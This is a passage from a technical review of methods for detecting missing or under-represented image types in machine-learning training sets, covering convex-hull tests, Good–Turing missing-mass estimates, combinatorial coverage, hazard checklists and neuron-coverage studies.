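Networks label these test images well even though nearly all of them lie outside the hull in the full space. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that whether an image lies inside the hull does not indicate how well a model will do on it.

Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, had also found that every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 lies outside the convex hull of the training set, but only moderately far outside. The farthest CIFAR-10 test image was about 3,500 units from the hull, while the average distance between two training images was 4,838. Random points would lie much farther out. So the test images resemble the training images even though they lie outside the hull.

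Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objects that Balestriero and colleagues measured in the wrong space. Points on a circle, for example, differ only in their angle, so a new point between two known ones is an interpolation in the everyday sense, but it lies outside the polygon that joins the known points with straight lines. Bonnasse-Gahot trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and used a second network to compress the first networks' 128-number embeddings. Four to eight numbers were enough to preserve accuracy, and in this compressed space almost all the test images were inside the hull.

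With 16 numbers per image, only about half the test images were inside the training set's hull, so Bonnasse-Gahot could test whether hull membership or distance to the nearest training image better predicted whether the network would be right. Distance was the better predictor. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) says that both sides are probably right. New images usually lie outside the hull in the full space but close to a curved, lower-dimensional surface that contains the training data, and networks probably do badly far from that surface.

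None of this gives a developer a way to find which types of image are missing from a training set. In pixel space, a new daylight photograph of a dog and a pencil sketch of a dog both lie outside the hull, so the test flags them both. The compressed space gives better results on ordinary test images, but Bonnasse-Gahot did not try it on drawings. A network that learned to compress photographs might also discard whatever distinguishes a sketch from a photograph.

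Distance in pixel space is a poor measure of similarity. Adding 30 to each of a photograph's 150,528 pixel values brightens it and moves it 30 × √150,528 ≈ 11,640 units. Changing each value by 100 in just 1% of the picture, perhaps covering the dog's face, moves it only 100 × √1,505 ≈ 3,880 units. The harmless brightening moves the picture three times as far as covering the face does. Yousefzadeh makes the same point about changing a cat's colour, background or position in the picture. Embeddings avoid some of these problems, but Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that a large distance between embeddings does not show that an image is out-of-distribution either.

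A simple calculation can detect one special kind of gap in a training set. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) uses "hyperpolation" for new points that vary in a direction in which the data never vary. For example, if a training set is made up entirely of greyscale images, every pixel has equal red, green and blue values. Adding and subtracting these images only produces more grey, so the calculation would show that the set contains no colour. But a large set of colour photographs usually varies in every direction, so the same calculation would not show that greyscale pictures or sketches are missing from it.

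### Undisclosed training sets

Outsiders usually cannot attempt any of these checks, because they cannot see the training images. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 questions about what they disclose, including what kinds of data went into the model, whether any third party has direct access to the data, and whether the description is detailed enough for someone else to reproduce the data. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was one of the topics on which companies disclosed least. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. The questions and companies changed between the two years, so the fall doesn't only reflect changes in disclosure. But most of the companies scored in both years scored lower in 2025, and some had stopped publishing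 information they once released.

Downloadable models are often no better. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. California and the European Union now require developers to publish summaries of their training data, but Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that such mandates do not reveal the practices, standards and rationales that shape AI systems.

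Access to a training set would not be enough to find what is missing from it. LAION was public, but the researchers who removed its drawings first had to decide to look for drawings. If every training set were published, more people could search for gaps, but they too would need to know what to search for.

### Logical and practical obstacles

Some of these obstacles are logical, and only information from outside the training set can remove them, however many images or computers a developer has. Others are practical, and better methods or greater openness could reduce them.

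| Obstacle | Kind | What would remove or reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| The images do not supply a list of image types | Logical | People choose a list for a particular use |
| The training set does not determine its future use | Logical | A description or sample of the images in use |
| New images without labels do not determine the model's accuracy | Logical | Labelled examples, or a correct assumption about the shift |
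| Known measures of distance do not reliably separate new types from ordinary new images | Practical | A better measure of similarity |
| Developers keep their training sets private | Practical | Publication or access for outside inspectors |

The row on distance is labelled "practical" because the theorem about hulls rules out only one measure. Another measure might still work for a particular use.

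### Estimating the share of unseen types

Once someone has chosen a list of types, a sample of images contains some evidence about the types missing from the sample. The standard method estimates the missing mass, which is the probability that the next image from the same source will be of a type not yet seen. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, compare the problem to drawing coloured balls from an urn, putting each one back, and asking how likely the next ball is to have a new colour.

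The Good–Turing estimate is the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of images. The derivation takes a few steps:

1. Let pᵢ be the probability that an image is of type i, and let n be the number of independently drawn images.
2. Type i is missing from all n images with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The expected missing mass is therefore the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ over all types.
3. Type i appears exactly once with probability npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, because any of the n images could be the one that shows it.
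4. Adding this up over all types gives the expected number of types seen once. Dividing by n gives the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹.
5. By step 2, this is exactly the expected missing mass after n − 1 images, which is almost the same as after n.

Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, also describe a more intuitive way to reach the formula. If we remove each image from the sample in turn, its type is missing from the remaining images only if that type appeared exactly once. The share of images whose type would be missing from the rest is therefore the number of types seen once divided by n.

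Suppose the company collects 10,000 images, sorts them into narrow types, such as "dog on snow at dusk", and finds that 60 types have only one image each. The estimate is 60/10,000, so about 0.6% of new images from the same source should be of an unseen type.

The estimate is quite precise for a sample of this size. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, show that its expected squared error is at most about 0.62/n for any source, which means a typical error below 0.8 percentage points here. If 25 types in the example appear exactly twice, their formula gives a typical error of about 0.1 points. Lee and Böhme found estimators with about 80% of Good–Turing's squared error.

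Very small probabilities are harder to estimate. Mossel and Ohannessian prove that no estimator can get the missing mass to within a small percentage of its true value for every possible source. They construct pairs of sources that can produce identical samples even though the missing mass is 40% larger for one than for the other. So even with an estimate that is very close in percentage points, a developer may not be able to tell whether dangerous images of an unseen kind will occur five times in a million or seven.

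### Where the estimate fails

The calculation assumes that future images come from the same source as the sample. Suppose that source never produces handwriting, but 20% of the images in actual use are handwritten words and the other 80% come from the original source. The share of images of unseen types is then

0.8 × 0.6% + 20% = 20.5%,

which is about 34 times the estimate. Nothing in the sample could have warned the company. The 10,000 images and the 60 types seen once would have been exactly the same if nobody had ever uploaded handwriting. This is the problem of the park and the school again, now with a number attached. A larger sample from the same source would make the 0.6% more precise and leave the 20% out.

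The result also depends on how finely people divide the images. All three estimates in this table could come from the same 10,000 images.

| How people sort the images | Types seen exactly once | Estimated missing mass |
|---|---|---|
| 20 broad types, each seen many times | 0 | 0% |
| Many narrow types | 60 | 0.6% |
| Every image is its own type | 10,000 | 100% |

Each figure is correct for its own list. The 0% means that new images from the source will almost certainly fall into one of the 20 broad types. But if one of those types is "dog outdoors", the 0% doesn't show whether the training set includes any dogs at dusk.

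The images also have to be independent, and in web collections they often aren't. If photographers usually upload ten shots of the same scene, even a very rare type will appear ten times or not at all. Few types will then appear exactly once, which makes the estimate too low. Counting photographers instead of photographs would partly fix this.

Finally, the estimate is a probability and does not identify the missing types. If a company estimates that 0.6% of new images will be of unseen types, it cannot tell from that figure whether to collect pictures of dogs in fog or cats behind glass.

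### Blind-spot mass

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the idea from types that are absent to types with too few examples. They divide the situations in which a system will operate into states. If P(x) is the probability of state x and N(x) is the number of examples of it in the sample, the blind-spot mass for a threshold τ is

B(τ) = the sum of P(x) over all states with N(x) < τ.

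With τ = 1, this is the missing mass. With τ = 5, it is the share of future cases that fall into states with fewer than five examples. A higher threshold is useful because having one sketch of a dog in the training set is hardly better than having none.

Pal and colleagues connect this quantity to accuracy by splitting the total into two parts:

accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy on well-supported states + B × accuracy on the others.

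If B is 20% and the model is right on 95% of well-supported cases and 50% of the others, its overall accuracy is 86%. The equation is always true, but it doesn't determine how accurate the model will be on states with few examples.

The tests used motion-sensor recordings and hospital records, not images. One dataset had 1,674 short recordings from wrist-worn sensors, covering 12 activities including walking and falling. A second test used a public dataset of similar recordings. To compare with another field, Pal and colleagues took 275 hospital admissions and treated each group of diagnosis codes as a state. At τ = 5, the blind-spot mass was 94.9% for both the hospital data and the wrist-sensor data. They take this agreement as evidence that poor coverage is a general problem in machine learning.

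The agreement is weak evidence for that conclusion because the result depends heavily on how finely they divided the data. In the hospital data, 94.9% means that about 261 of the 275 admissions had a diagnosis group that appeared fewer than five times, which is unsurprising with so few admissions and so many possible diagnoses. For the wrist sensors, they reached 94.9% only after splitting the activities into much finer states by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement. In the public dataset, adding tilt and intensity raised the number of states from 14 to 78, and the blind-spot mass also increased.

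Blind-spot mass is still useful when a team has agreed on its states and has a random sample from real use. The team can use it to find which states account for most of the poorly supported cases. Pal and colleagues also propose weighting states by how much harm an error would do. A team could then collect more recordings of falls before collecting more of walking.

But it has the same limits as Good–Turing estimation. People still have to name the states, and the sample still has to come from the same source as the data the system will handle in use. The published figures also leave out states with no examples. Pal and colleagues present the method as an application of Good–Turing, but they calculated their results by setting each state's probability to its share of the sample, which gives an unseen state a probability of zero. If nobody had worn a sensor while swimming, swimming would add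 nothing to the reported blind-spot mass, however many customers later swam with the device.

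## What can be checked once someone has named the attributes that matter?

Once people have named the attributes that matter for a particular use, they can find gaps by counting. An attribute is a property of an image with a fixed set of values, such as lighting with the values day, dusk and night. If every training image has these labels, a program can list each combination of values that the training set lacks. Models often do badly on the missing combinations, but the drop in accuracy varies widely, and a single coverage score for the whole set can predict accuracy poorly.

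### Counting combinations

Suppose the company has widened its animal recogniser's training set and labelled every image with five attributes:

| Attribute | Values |
|---|---|
| Medium | Photograph, painting, pencil sketch, handwriting |
| Colour | Full colour, greyscale, sepia |
| Light | Daylight, dusk, lamplight |
| Viewpoint | Straight on, from the side, from above |
| Background | Plain, cluttered |

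For a sketch or a handwritten slip, light and viewpoint describe how someone photographed the paper.

These values allow 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 216 full combinations. Covering them all takes a lot of images, so software testers, who developed the method, usually count smaller combinations. Medium and colour, for example, form 12 pairs of values. The ten ways of choosing two attributes give 89 pairs in total.

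Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define the t-way combinatorial coverage of a dataset D as

CCₜ(D) = |Dₜ| / |Uₜ|,

where Dₜ is the set of combinations of t values that appear in D, and Uₜ is the set of all valid ones. For pairs, t is 2.

The company's training set has photographs and paintings in every colour, light, viewpoint and background. It also has 12 pencil sketches, all of them greyscale, lamplit, seen straight on and against a plain background. It has no handwriting. The count of pairs is then:

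- all 45 pairs that don't involve medium
- all 22 pairs with a photograph or a painting
- 4 of the 11 pairs with a pencil sketch
- none of the 11 pairs with handwriting

That makes 71 of 89 pairs, or a two-way coverage of 80%.

The list of 18 missing pairs is more useful than the coverage percentage, which is easy to raise. Each new image has one value for every attribute, so it can cover as many as four missing pairs at once. Three handwritten slips and two sketches, chosen well, would bring coverage to 100%, but three slips would not be enough to teach a model to read.

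A dataset that covers every pair of attribute values can still lack larger combinations, such as a sepia painting seen from above at dusk. Software testers accept such gaps because, as Cody and colleagues note, interactions among a few components cause nearly all software failures. Image recognisers' errors may not follow the same pattern.

### Comparing the training set with images from use

The 89 pairs include many that users may never upload. Cody and colleagues therefore also use set-difference coverage, which compares two sets of images with each other and ignores combinations that appear in neither:

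SDCCₜ(use, training) = |useₜ \ trainingₜ| / |useₜ|.

The numerator counts the combinations that appear in the sample from use but not in the training set. A score of 0 means the training set has every combination in the sample, and 1 means it has none.

Suppose a sample of the school's uploads contains photographs and handwriting, and has 60 different pairs of attribute values. Of these, 40 don't involve medium, 11 involve photographs and 9 involve handwriting. Only the 9 handwriting pairs are missing from the training set, so the set-difference coverage is 9/60, or 15%. For the wildlife park, which receives only photographs, it would be 0% with the same training set.

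The 15% is a share of the pairs, and the share of uploads affected can be very different, because a pair that appears in one upload counts as much as a pair that appears in a thousand. If a fifth of the school's uploads are handwriting, a fifth of all its uploads contain a missing pair.

Swapping the two sets gives a different number. Of the 71 pairs in the training set, 20 don't appear in the school's sample, so SDCC₂(training, use) is 20/71, or 28%. In some experiments this reversed score has tracked errors better than the original, though it seems less relevant to finding gaps.

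### Reporting only the most general gaps

A full list of gaps can be long and repetitive. If a training set has no handwriting, it also has no greyscale handwriting, no greyscale handwriting at dusk, and so on.

*Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) solves this with patterns that contain wildcards. A pattern has one position for each attribute, and each position holds either a value or an X, which matches any value. In the example, (handwriting, X, X, X, X) matches every handwritten image, and (handwriting, greyscale, X, X, X) matches only the greyscale ones.

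The user chooses a threshold τ, and a pattern is uncovered if fewer than τ images match it. Asudeh and colleagues suggest about 30, a statistical rule of thumb. The program reports only what they call maximal uncovered patterns, which become covered if any one of their values is replaced with a wildcard.

The handwriting pattern includes 191 more specific patterns, which the report replaces with one line. With a threshold of 1, the 18 missing pairs reduce to eight lines, one for handwriting and seven for sketches, such as (pencil sketch, sepia, X, X, X). With a threshold of 30, the 12 sketches are too few for any kind of sketch to count as covered, so one line replaces the seven about sketches. If photographs and paintings are plentiful, the report on single values and pairs then has only two lines, "handwriting" and "pencil sketch".

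The higher threshold also makes it harder to close a gap by adding only a few images. The company would need at least 90 handwritten images to have 30 in each of the three colours. Asudeh and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set of additions is computationally hard in general. Their program uses a shortcut, repeatedly picking the combination that fills the most remaining gaps.

Some gaps don't need filling. A dataset about people may contain no teenagers with graduate degrees because hardly any exist. Asudeh and colleagues rely on a person who knows the field to choose the attributes and rule out such combinations.

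### When the report itself becomes too long

Even the shortened report can grow exponentially with the number of attributes. Asudeh and colleagues prove this with a dataset of n items and n yes-or-no attributes, where n is even. Item 1 has a 1 for the first attribute and 0 for the rest, item 2 has a 1 only for the second, and so on. The threshold is n/2 + 1.

1. A pattern that requires a single 1 and has wildcards elsewhere matches only one item, so it is uncovered. Turning its 1 into a wildcard gives a pattern that matches all n items. This makes n maximal uncovered patterns.
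2. A pattern that requires m zeros and has wildcards elsewhere excludes exactly m items, so it matches n − m.
3. If m is n/2, the pattern matches n/2 items, one too few. Turning any of its zeros into a wildcard lets in one more item, which is enough. Every choice of n/2 attributes therefore gives another maximal uncovered pattern.

The total number of patterns is n + C(n, n/2), where C(n, n/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the n attributes. For 4 attributes, the total is 10. For 20 attributes, it is 184,776, even though the dataset has only 20 items. Adding two more attributes nearly quadruples the total.

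The search is usually faster on real data. On a million Airbnb listings, the programs found all the maximal uncovered patterns for 17 attributes in under two minutes. When Asudeh and colleagues limited the search to gaps involving one or two attributes, the fastest program handled 35 attributes in about ten seconds. The limit makes sense because a gap such as "no sketches" affects far more images than one that depends on five attributes at once.

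### Buying the missing labels

These methods need every image to be labelled for every attribute, and most image collections don't include those labels. A developer could use an existing model to add them, but that model can fail on the rare groups. Mousavi, Shahbazi and Asudeh, in *Data Coverage for Detecting Representation Bias in Image Datasets*, ran the face-analysis program DeepFace on 3,000 photographs, 20 of them of women. It identified gender correctly in 96.5% of the photographs, but only 8% of the people it labelled as women were women. Its count would therefore have greatly overstated the number of women in the collection.

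Mousavi and colleagues instead paid people to answer yes-or-no questions about up to 50 images at a time. To find out whether the animal training set has at least 50 sketches, the company would show workers a set of 50 images and ask whether any of them is a pencil sketch. If the answer is no, it can set aside all 50 images for the price of one question. If the answer is yes, it splits the set in half and asks about the first half. If the first half has no sketches, the second half must have at least one, so the company doesn't need to pay to ask about it. The company stops once the answers guarantee at least 50 sketches or no images remain to check.

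For N images, n images per question and a threshold of τ, the number of questions grows at worst in proportion to N/n + τ log n. Mousavi and colleagues tested the method on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, with 1,522 photographs that included 215 women. The method took 71 to 75 questions to establish that there were at least 50 women, while asking about one photograph at a time took 284 to 386. Three workers answered each question, and the majority vote corrected for the 1.36% of the 660 individual answers that were wrong. The experiments cost $52.92, including the website's fees.

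Proving that something is missing takes more work than proving that it is there, because workers have to see every image. Confirming that a set of 10,000 images contains no handwriting would take 200 questions. At five cents per answer, three answers per question and a 20% fee, this would cost $36. The same check on 400 million images, the size of CLIP's training set, would take eight million questions and cost about $1.4 million, and it would cover only one value of one attribute. A random sample would be much cheaper, but it could miss a rare type of image.

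Models' labels can still reduce the number of questions people have to answer, if people check the labels. In a collection of 994 photographs where DeepFace's labels for women were almost always right, Mousavi and colleagues needed 14 to 17 questions to confirm that there were enough women, compared with 80 without the labels. When the labels were less accurate, using them sometimes took more questions than asking people alone.

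### Where lists of attributes come from

A developer can list attributes based on experience or complaints about earlier products, or ask a language model to propose some. Safety engineers use more systematic methods, such as the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which the chemical industry developed. Experts divide a plant into parts, list the properties of each part, and combine every property with a fixed set of guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". For a pipe, "less flow" might mean a blockage.

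Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, in *CV-HAZOP*, applied this to computer vision. They divided the imaging process into seven parts: light sources, the air or other substance that light passes through, single objects, interactions between objects, the camera's optics, its electronics, and the algorithm. These parts had 52 properties in all, and combining each property with 17 guide words gave 884 prompts. Some prompts had no sensible meaning and others had several, so the resulting public checklist had 947 entries. According to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, nine experts spent a year on it.

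One entry shows how the procedure works:

1. The part is a light source, and the property is its intensity.
2. The guide word is "more".
3. The experts interpret this as a light source that shines more strongly than expected.
4. The consequence is too much light in the scene.
5. The hazard is that lit objects are overexposed.

A developer then searches the test images for an overexposed object. If there isn't one, the entry describes the picture that someone should take.

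The checklist has since grown. Murschitz's *Testing robustness of Computer Vision* (2018) reports about 1,500 entries, and *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022), by Hu, Salay and colleagues, reports 1,470. Hu and colleagues found that 954 of these could apply to changes in a single image. They also compared the list with 50 image alterations from two widely used software collections, and 45 matched an entry. Only 31 of the 45 could vary smoothly in strength, and those 31 corresponded to just eight entries, including defocus blur. A developer who tests a model with dozens of standard alterations may therefore be testing only a few different hazards.

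Hu and colleagues also offer a way to decide how far a test should go along a scale such as brightness. They showed altered pictures to about 2,000 people and measured how much the pictures could change before people became worse at recognising cars. For artificial frost, the limit was 0.84 on a scale where 0 means no visible loss of quality. They then require that a model's accuracy not drop for changes up to that limit. This gives a reason for where the test stops, but someone must still choose whether the human limit is the right one, because some uses need models that see better than people do.

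A general checklist has to be narrowed before anyone can use it. In *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (2017), Zendel, Honauer and colleagues adapted one to stereo vision, which estimates distance from two cameras side by side, by reducing about 750 general entries to 117 specific ones. For example, the property "transparency" with the guide word "less" became fog or haze that hides objects more the farther away they are. They then searched several popular test datasets and found clear examples of 48 hazards. Another 50 appeared in none of the datasets, including a cracked lens, dried mud on one camera and a cloud of pollen. The rest were disputed or lacked usable measurements. Each of the 50 missing entries describes a picture to collect, which is the kind of result a coverage check should give.

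The checklist starts from the imaging process, so it covers glare, blur and fog well. It may cover drawings less well, because every part of that process works normally when a camera photographs a pencil sketch in good light. An expert going through the guide words could therefore easily fail to think of sketches.

Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, propose a similar approach for damaged or degraded car cameras. They list 22 factors in five groups and give each factor two or three states. A scratch on the lens, for example, can be insignificant, tolerable or bad enough to impair detection. Experts note which factors tend to occur together and remove combinations that make no sense. This leaves the following grids:

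| Group of factors | Example | Situations |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing differences | Misaligned lens | 72 |
| Changes over time | Ageing electronics | 36 |
| Use | Scratched lens | 108 |
| Environment | Low light | 12 |
| Interactions with the car | Distortion by the windscreen | 24 |

Each situation then becomes part of a safety requirement, such as detecting pedestrians near a crossing from 50 metres away under the conditions in that row.

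The five grids have a manageable 252 rows in all because each grid combines factors only within its own group. No row combines a scratched lens with low light, although the two together could be worse than either alone. Combining all five grids would give about 80.6 million situations. Shahbeigi and colleagues present the method as a proposal and leave choosing the most important situations to future work. They did not test whether the grids predict errors.

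### Whether gaps predict errors

The most direct evidence comes from leaving a known group out of the training data. Mousavi and colleagues trained a network to detect drowsy drivers from 26,480 infrared images of open and closed eyes, none from people wearing glasses. It was 91.5% accurate overall but only 81% for people with glasses. The difference shrank as the team added up to 100 images each of open and closed eyes from people with glasses.

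They also trained a network on only white faces to identify gender. Its accuracy on Black faces was only about one percentage point lower than its overall accuracy. A coverage check would report the two missing groups in the same way, although accuracy dropped about ten times as much for one as for the other.

Asudeh and colleagues found larger losses in a dataset that contains no images. They examined criminal records for 6,889 people, using sex, age, race and marital status as attributes. With a threshold of 10, every value was covered when considered on its own, but there were 65 maximal uncovered patterns, 19 of them involving just two attributes. A model trained to predict reoffending was 76% accurate overall, but less than 50% accurate for Hispanic women when none were in the training data. Adding up to 80 of them improved accuracy for this group but left overall accuracy at 76%, so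 the problem could not be detected from overall accuracy. But the test included only 20 Hispanic women, so the exact accuracy for this group is very uncertain.

Checklist entries also tend to mark difficult images. In the original CV-HAZOP study, Zendel and colleagues outlined the parts of stereo images that contained a hazard and measured the errors of six stereo methods. Error rates in the outlined areas were 1.05 to 2.23 times those in the images as a whole, and typically about 1.6 times. Boxes of the same size placed at random had roughly normal error rates, so the size of the areas was not the cause. The experiment shows that the experts could identify difficult conditions, which is useful for choosing tests. It could not measure the effect of leaving those conditions out of a training set, because the six methods were designed by hand and had no training images.

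The evidence is weaker for coverage scores that summarise a whole dataset. Cody and colleagues trained a network on upright handwritten digits from MNIST and tested it on digits rotated by up to 90 degrees. They used four attributes: the digit, whether its shape has a closed loop, how much ink it has, and its position in the embedding space of an autoencoder, which they divided into 25 regions. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress and rebuild images. The table gives the set-difference coverage for pairs of attribute values, which is the share of one dataset's pairs that are missing from the other, in both directions.

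| Rotation | Accuracy | Pairs in upright images that rotated images lack | Pairs in rotated images that upright images lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| 15° | 95% | 4% | 7% |
| 30° | 75% | 6% | 5% |
| 45° | 44% | 9% | 10% |
| 60° | 27% | 15% | 7% |
| 75° | 20% | 25% | 7% |
| 90° | 17% | 28% | 9% |

The last column measures what is missing from the training set, which a developer would want to know. Its values are about the same at 15 degrees, where the network is nearly always right, as at 75 degrees, where it is usually wrong. Only the reversed score rises steadily as accuracy falls.

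The reversed score is an unreliable guide in general, because it is also high for any sample with little variety. A single daylight photograph of a dog shows only ten of the 71 pairs in the animal training set. The other 61 are missing, so the score is 86%, although the recogniser would almost certainly label the photograph correctly.

The choice of attributes mattered even more. Cody and colleagues had rotated the digits, but angle was not one of their four attributes. When they left out the autoencoder regions, they found no correlation between coverage and errors, because rotation hardly changes the ink or the loops. If angle had been an attribute, every rotated image would have counted as uncovered.

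Coverage was better at predicting which individual images the network would get wrong. At 45 degrees, the network was right on 49% of images whose pairs all appeared in the training set and 18% of those with at least one missing pair. At 90 degrees, the figures were 21% and 9%, so the network was still wrong on most of the 6,848 images with no missing pairs.

Collecting only uncovered images may not help either. When Cody and colleagues trained the network further on only uncovered images at 60, 75 or 90 degrees, its accuracy did not improve. They suggest that these images were unusual cases, so the network learned little from them about typical ones. Adding images from the wider regions around the uncovered ones worked better than adding random images alone.

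Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification*, tested the reversed score on six datasets of measurements and categories, such as the chemistry of wines. They compared the score for cases a classifier got right with the score for cases it got wrong. The difference depended heavily on the dataset. They also replaced the original attributes with ones that a program had learned in order to separate the classes better. This increased the difference in 10 of 18 comparisons and reduced it in 3.

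This is limited support for the score, because part of the difference may come from the sizes of the two groups. Most of the classifiers were right much more often than wrong, and a small group of cases naturally contains fewer combinations than a large one. Cody and Freeman also found a larger difference for more accurate classifiers, which make fewer errors and so have a smaller second group.

### An attribute nobody named

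Suppose the company had chosen colour, light, viewpoint and background but had not thought of medium. The values of these four attributes form 45 pairs, and the training set contains all of them, so two-way coverage would rise from 80% to 100%. The school's sample would contain 40 pairs, none of them missing from the training set, so set-difference coverage would fall from 15% to 0%. The list of maximal uncovered patterns would have no entry for handwriting, whatever the threshold. A handwritten slip would count as a greyscale picture taken straight on against a plain background, and the training set has plenty of those.

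## Can software find the gaps without a list made in advance?

Software can find some gaps that nobody has named, but only if it has images that reveal them. These might be a few rare examples in the training set, a second collection to compare with it, or labelled images that the model gets wrong. If a type of image appears in none of these, the software needs a suggestion from elsewhere. Suggestions can come from language models or groups of people, but neither source can show that a list is complete.

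### Sparse regions in a training set

One approach uses embeddings instead of named attributes. A program computes an embedding for every training image, measures how far each one is from its neighbours, and reports the most isolated images. DataEval, a Python toolkit for checking datasets, has a function for finding such images. Its guide *How to detect undersampled data subsets* applies the function to 2,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. An autoencoder first compresses each digit to ten numbers, and the function then returns the most isolated 1%, or 20 images. These included some oddly shaped 2s and 7s, so the set may need more digits like them. According to the guide, some of the other flagged digits could just be outliers.

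With this setting, the function returns 20 of the 2,000 images however good or bad the coverage is. A person has to look at them and decide whether they point to a real gap.

Suppose the company uses a program that flags any image in its animal training set that is far from its 20th-nearest neighbour. The set has 12 pencil sketches. Each has at most 11 other sketches near it, so its 20th-nearest neighbour is some other kind of image and probably far away. The program would flag all 12. If the set instead had 30 very similar sketches by one artist, each would have 29 close neighbours and the program would flag none of them, even though 30 drawings by one artist are still a poor sample of how people draw.

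The program can only return images from the training set, which has no handwriting. Searching for empty regions between the embeddings doesn't solve this. Dividing each of the ten numbers in the MNIST example into five ranges gives 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, cells. The 2,000 digits can occupy at most 0.02% of them, and nothing distinguishes the empty cells that correspond to a useful missing image from those that correspond to no image anyone would make.

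The result also depends on which differences the embedding preserves. *Visual Data-Type Understanding Does Not Emerge from Scaling Vision-Language Models* (Udandarao, Burg and colleagues, 2023) used 50 pictures of animals and 27 altered versions of each, including sketches, cartoons, and rotated and noisy pictures. In a two-dimensional plot of CLIP's embeddings, the images clustered by animal, and most of the alterations were mixed together. A sketch of a dog could therefore lie among photographs of dogs and appear well covered by the training data.

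A two-dimensional plot can hide differences that exist in the full embedding. But Udandarao and colleagues suggest that CLIP discards information about how an image looks in favour of information about what it shows, which would help explain why it recognises objects in so many styles. If so, an embedding that is good for recognising animals may be poor for finding missing types of image.

### Neuron coverage

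Neuron coverage measures the share of a network's neurons that a set of test images activates. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced it by analogy with code coverage, the share of a program's code that its tests run. Code coverage reveals little about a neural network, because the same code processes every input. For most of the networks that Pei and colleagues tested, a single random input ran all of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons.

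Let N be the set of neurons, T the set of test images, and out(n, x) the output of neuron n for image x. For a chosen threshold t, neuron coverage is

NC(T) = |{n in N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|.

If a network has 1,000 neurons and 600 of them exceed the threshold for at least one test image, coverage is 60%.

DeepXplore altered test images both to activate more neurons and to make several networks built for the same task disagree. When networks disagree, at least one must be wrong, so the program can find errors without anyone labelling the images. In one case, a steering network correctly turned left on a road image but turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version. The program found thousands of errors in 15 networks, and retraining on its images raised accuracy by up to 3%. The method worked as a whole, but these results don't show how much activating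 more neurons contributed, because the program also searched for disagreements.

The coverage figure depends heavily on the threshold, so the same tests can look almost complete or very poor. In *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that coverage of a 54-layer network on a fixed set of small colour photographs fell from 99.95% at a threshold of 0.3 to 20.36% at 0.9.

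Two studies in 2020 tested whether higher coverage is worth pursuing. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, modified two methods of making adversarial examples so that the examples also activated more neurons. They produced 2,095 sets of test images for eight networks and compared coverage with three qualities that a good set of tests should have. The table shows how many of the 64 results for each quality had a strong positive correlation with coverage, and how many had a negative one.

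| Quality of the test images | Strong positive correlation | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| They cause errors | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| They look realistic | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| They produce a balanced mix of answers | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the goal when generating tests, because raising it can make the tests worse in other ways. They do not conclude that the measure is useless.

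In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020), Yan, Tao and colleagues retrained networks on images that gave different levels of coverage. Using eight networks and three datasets, they found that higher coverage did not consistently make networks more accurate on adversarial examples. Methods guided by coverage also tended to alter images more visibly than standard attacks did. A replication with nine networks and four datasets, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), confirmed the main findings. Retraining on examples that raised coverage worked no better than retraining on other examples.

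These studies mostly judged coverage by adversarial examples, so they are weaker evidence about natural changes such as a move from photographs to drawings. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, argue that a test set's coverage is separate from its ability to find faults. A test set of unusual cases may expose many faults while leaving most ordinary cases untested.

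Kim and colleagues mainly criticize a newer measure, Neural Coverage, which is based on how much neurons' outputs vary. They show that the score can fall when tests are added. If two images give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two images with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger set includes the original two images. The measure's developers avoided this by ignoring any image that lowers the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. The final score is 62.5 if the +5 and −5 images come first and 100 if they come last. In experiments, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%.

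Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested several coverage measures on language models in *Antidote or Placebo?*. In most cases, coverage rose as the inputs became more varied, but inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with random noise. The measures seem to respond to new inputs whether or not these reveal a fault.

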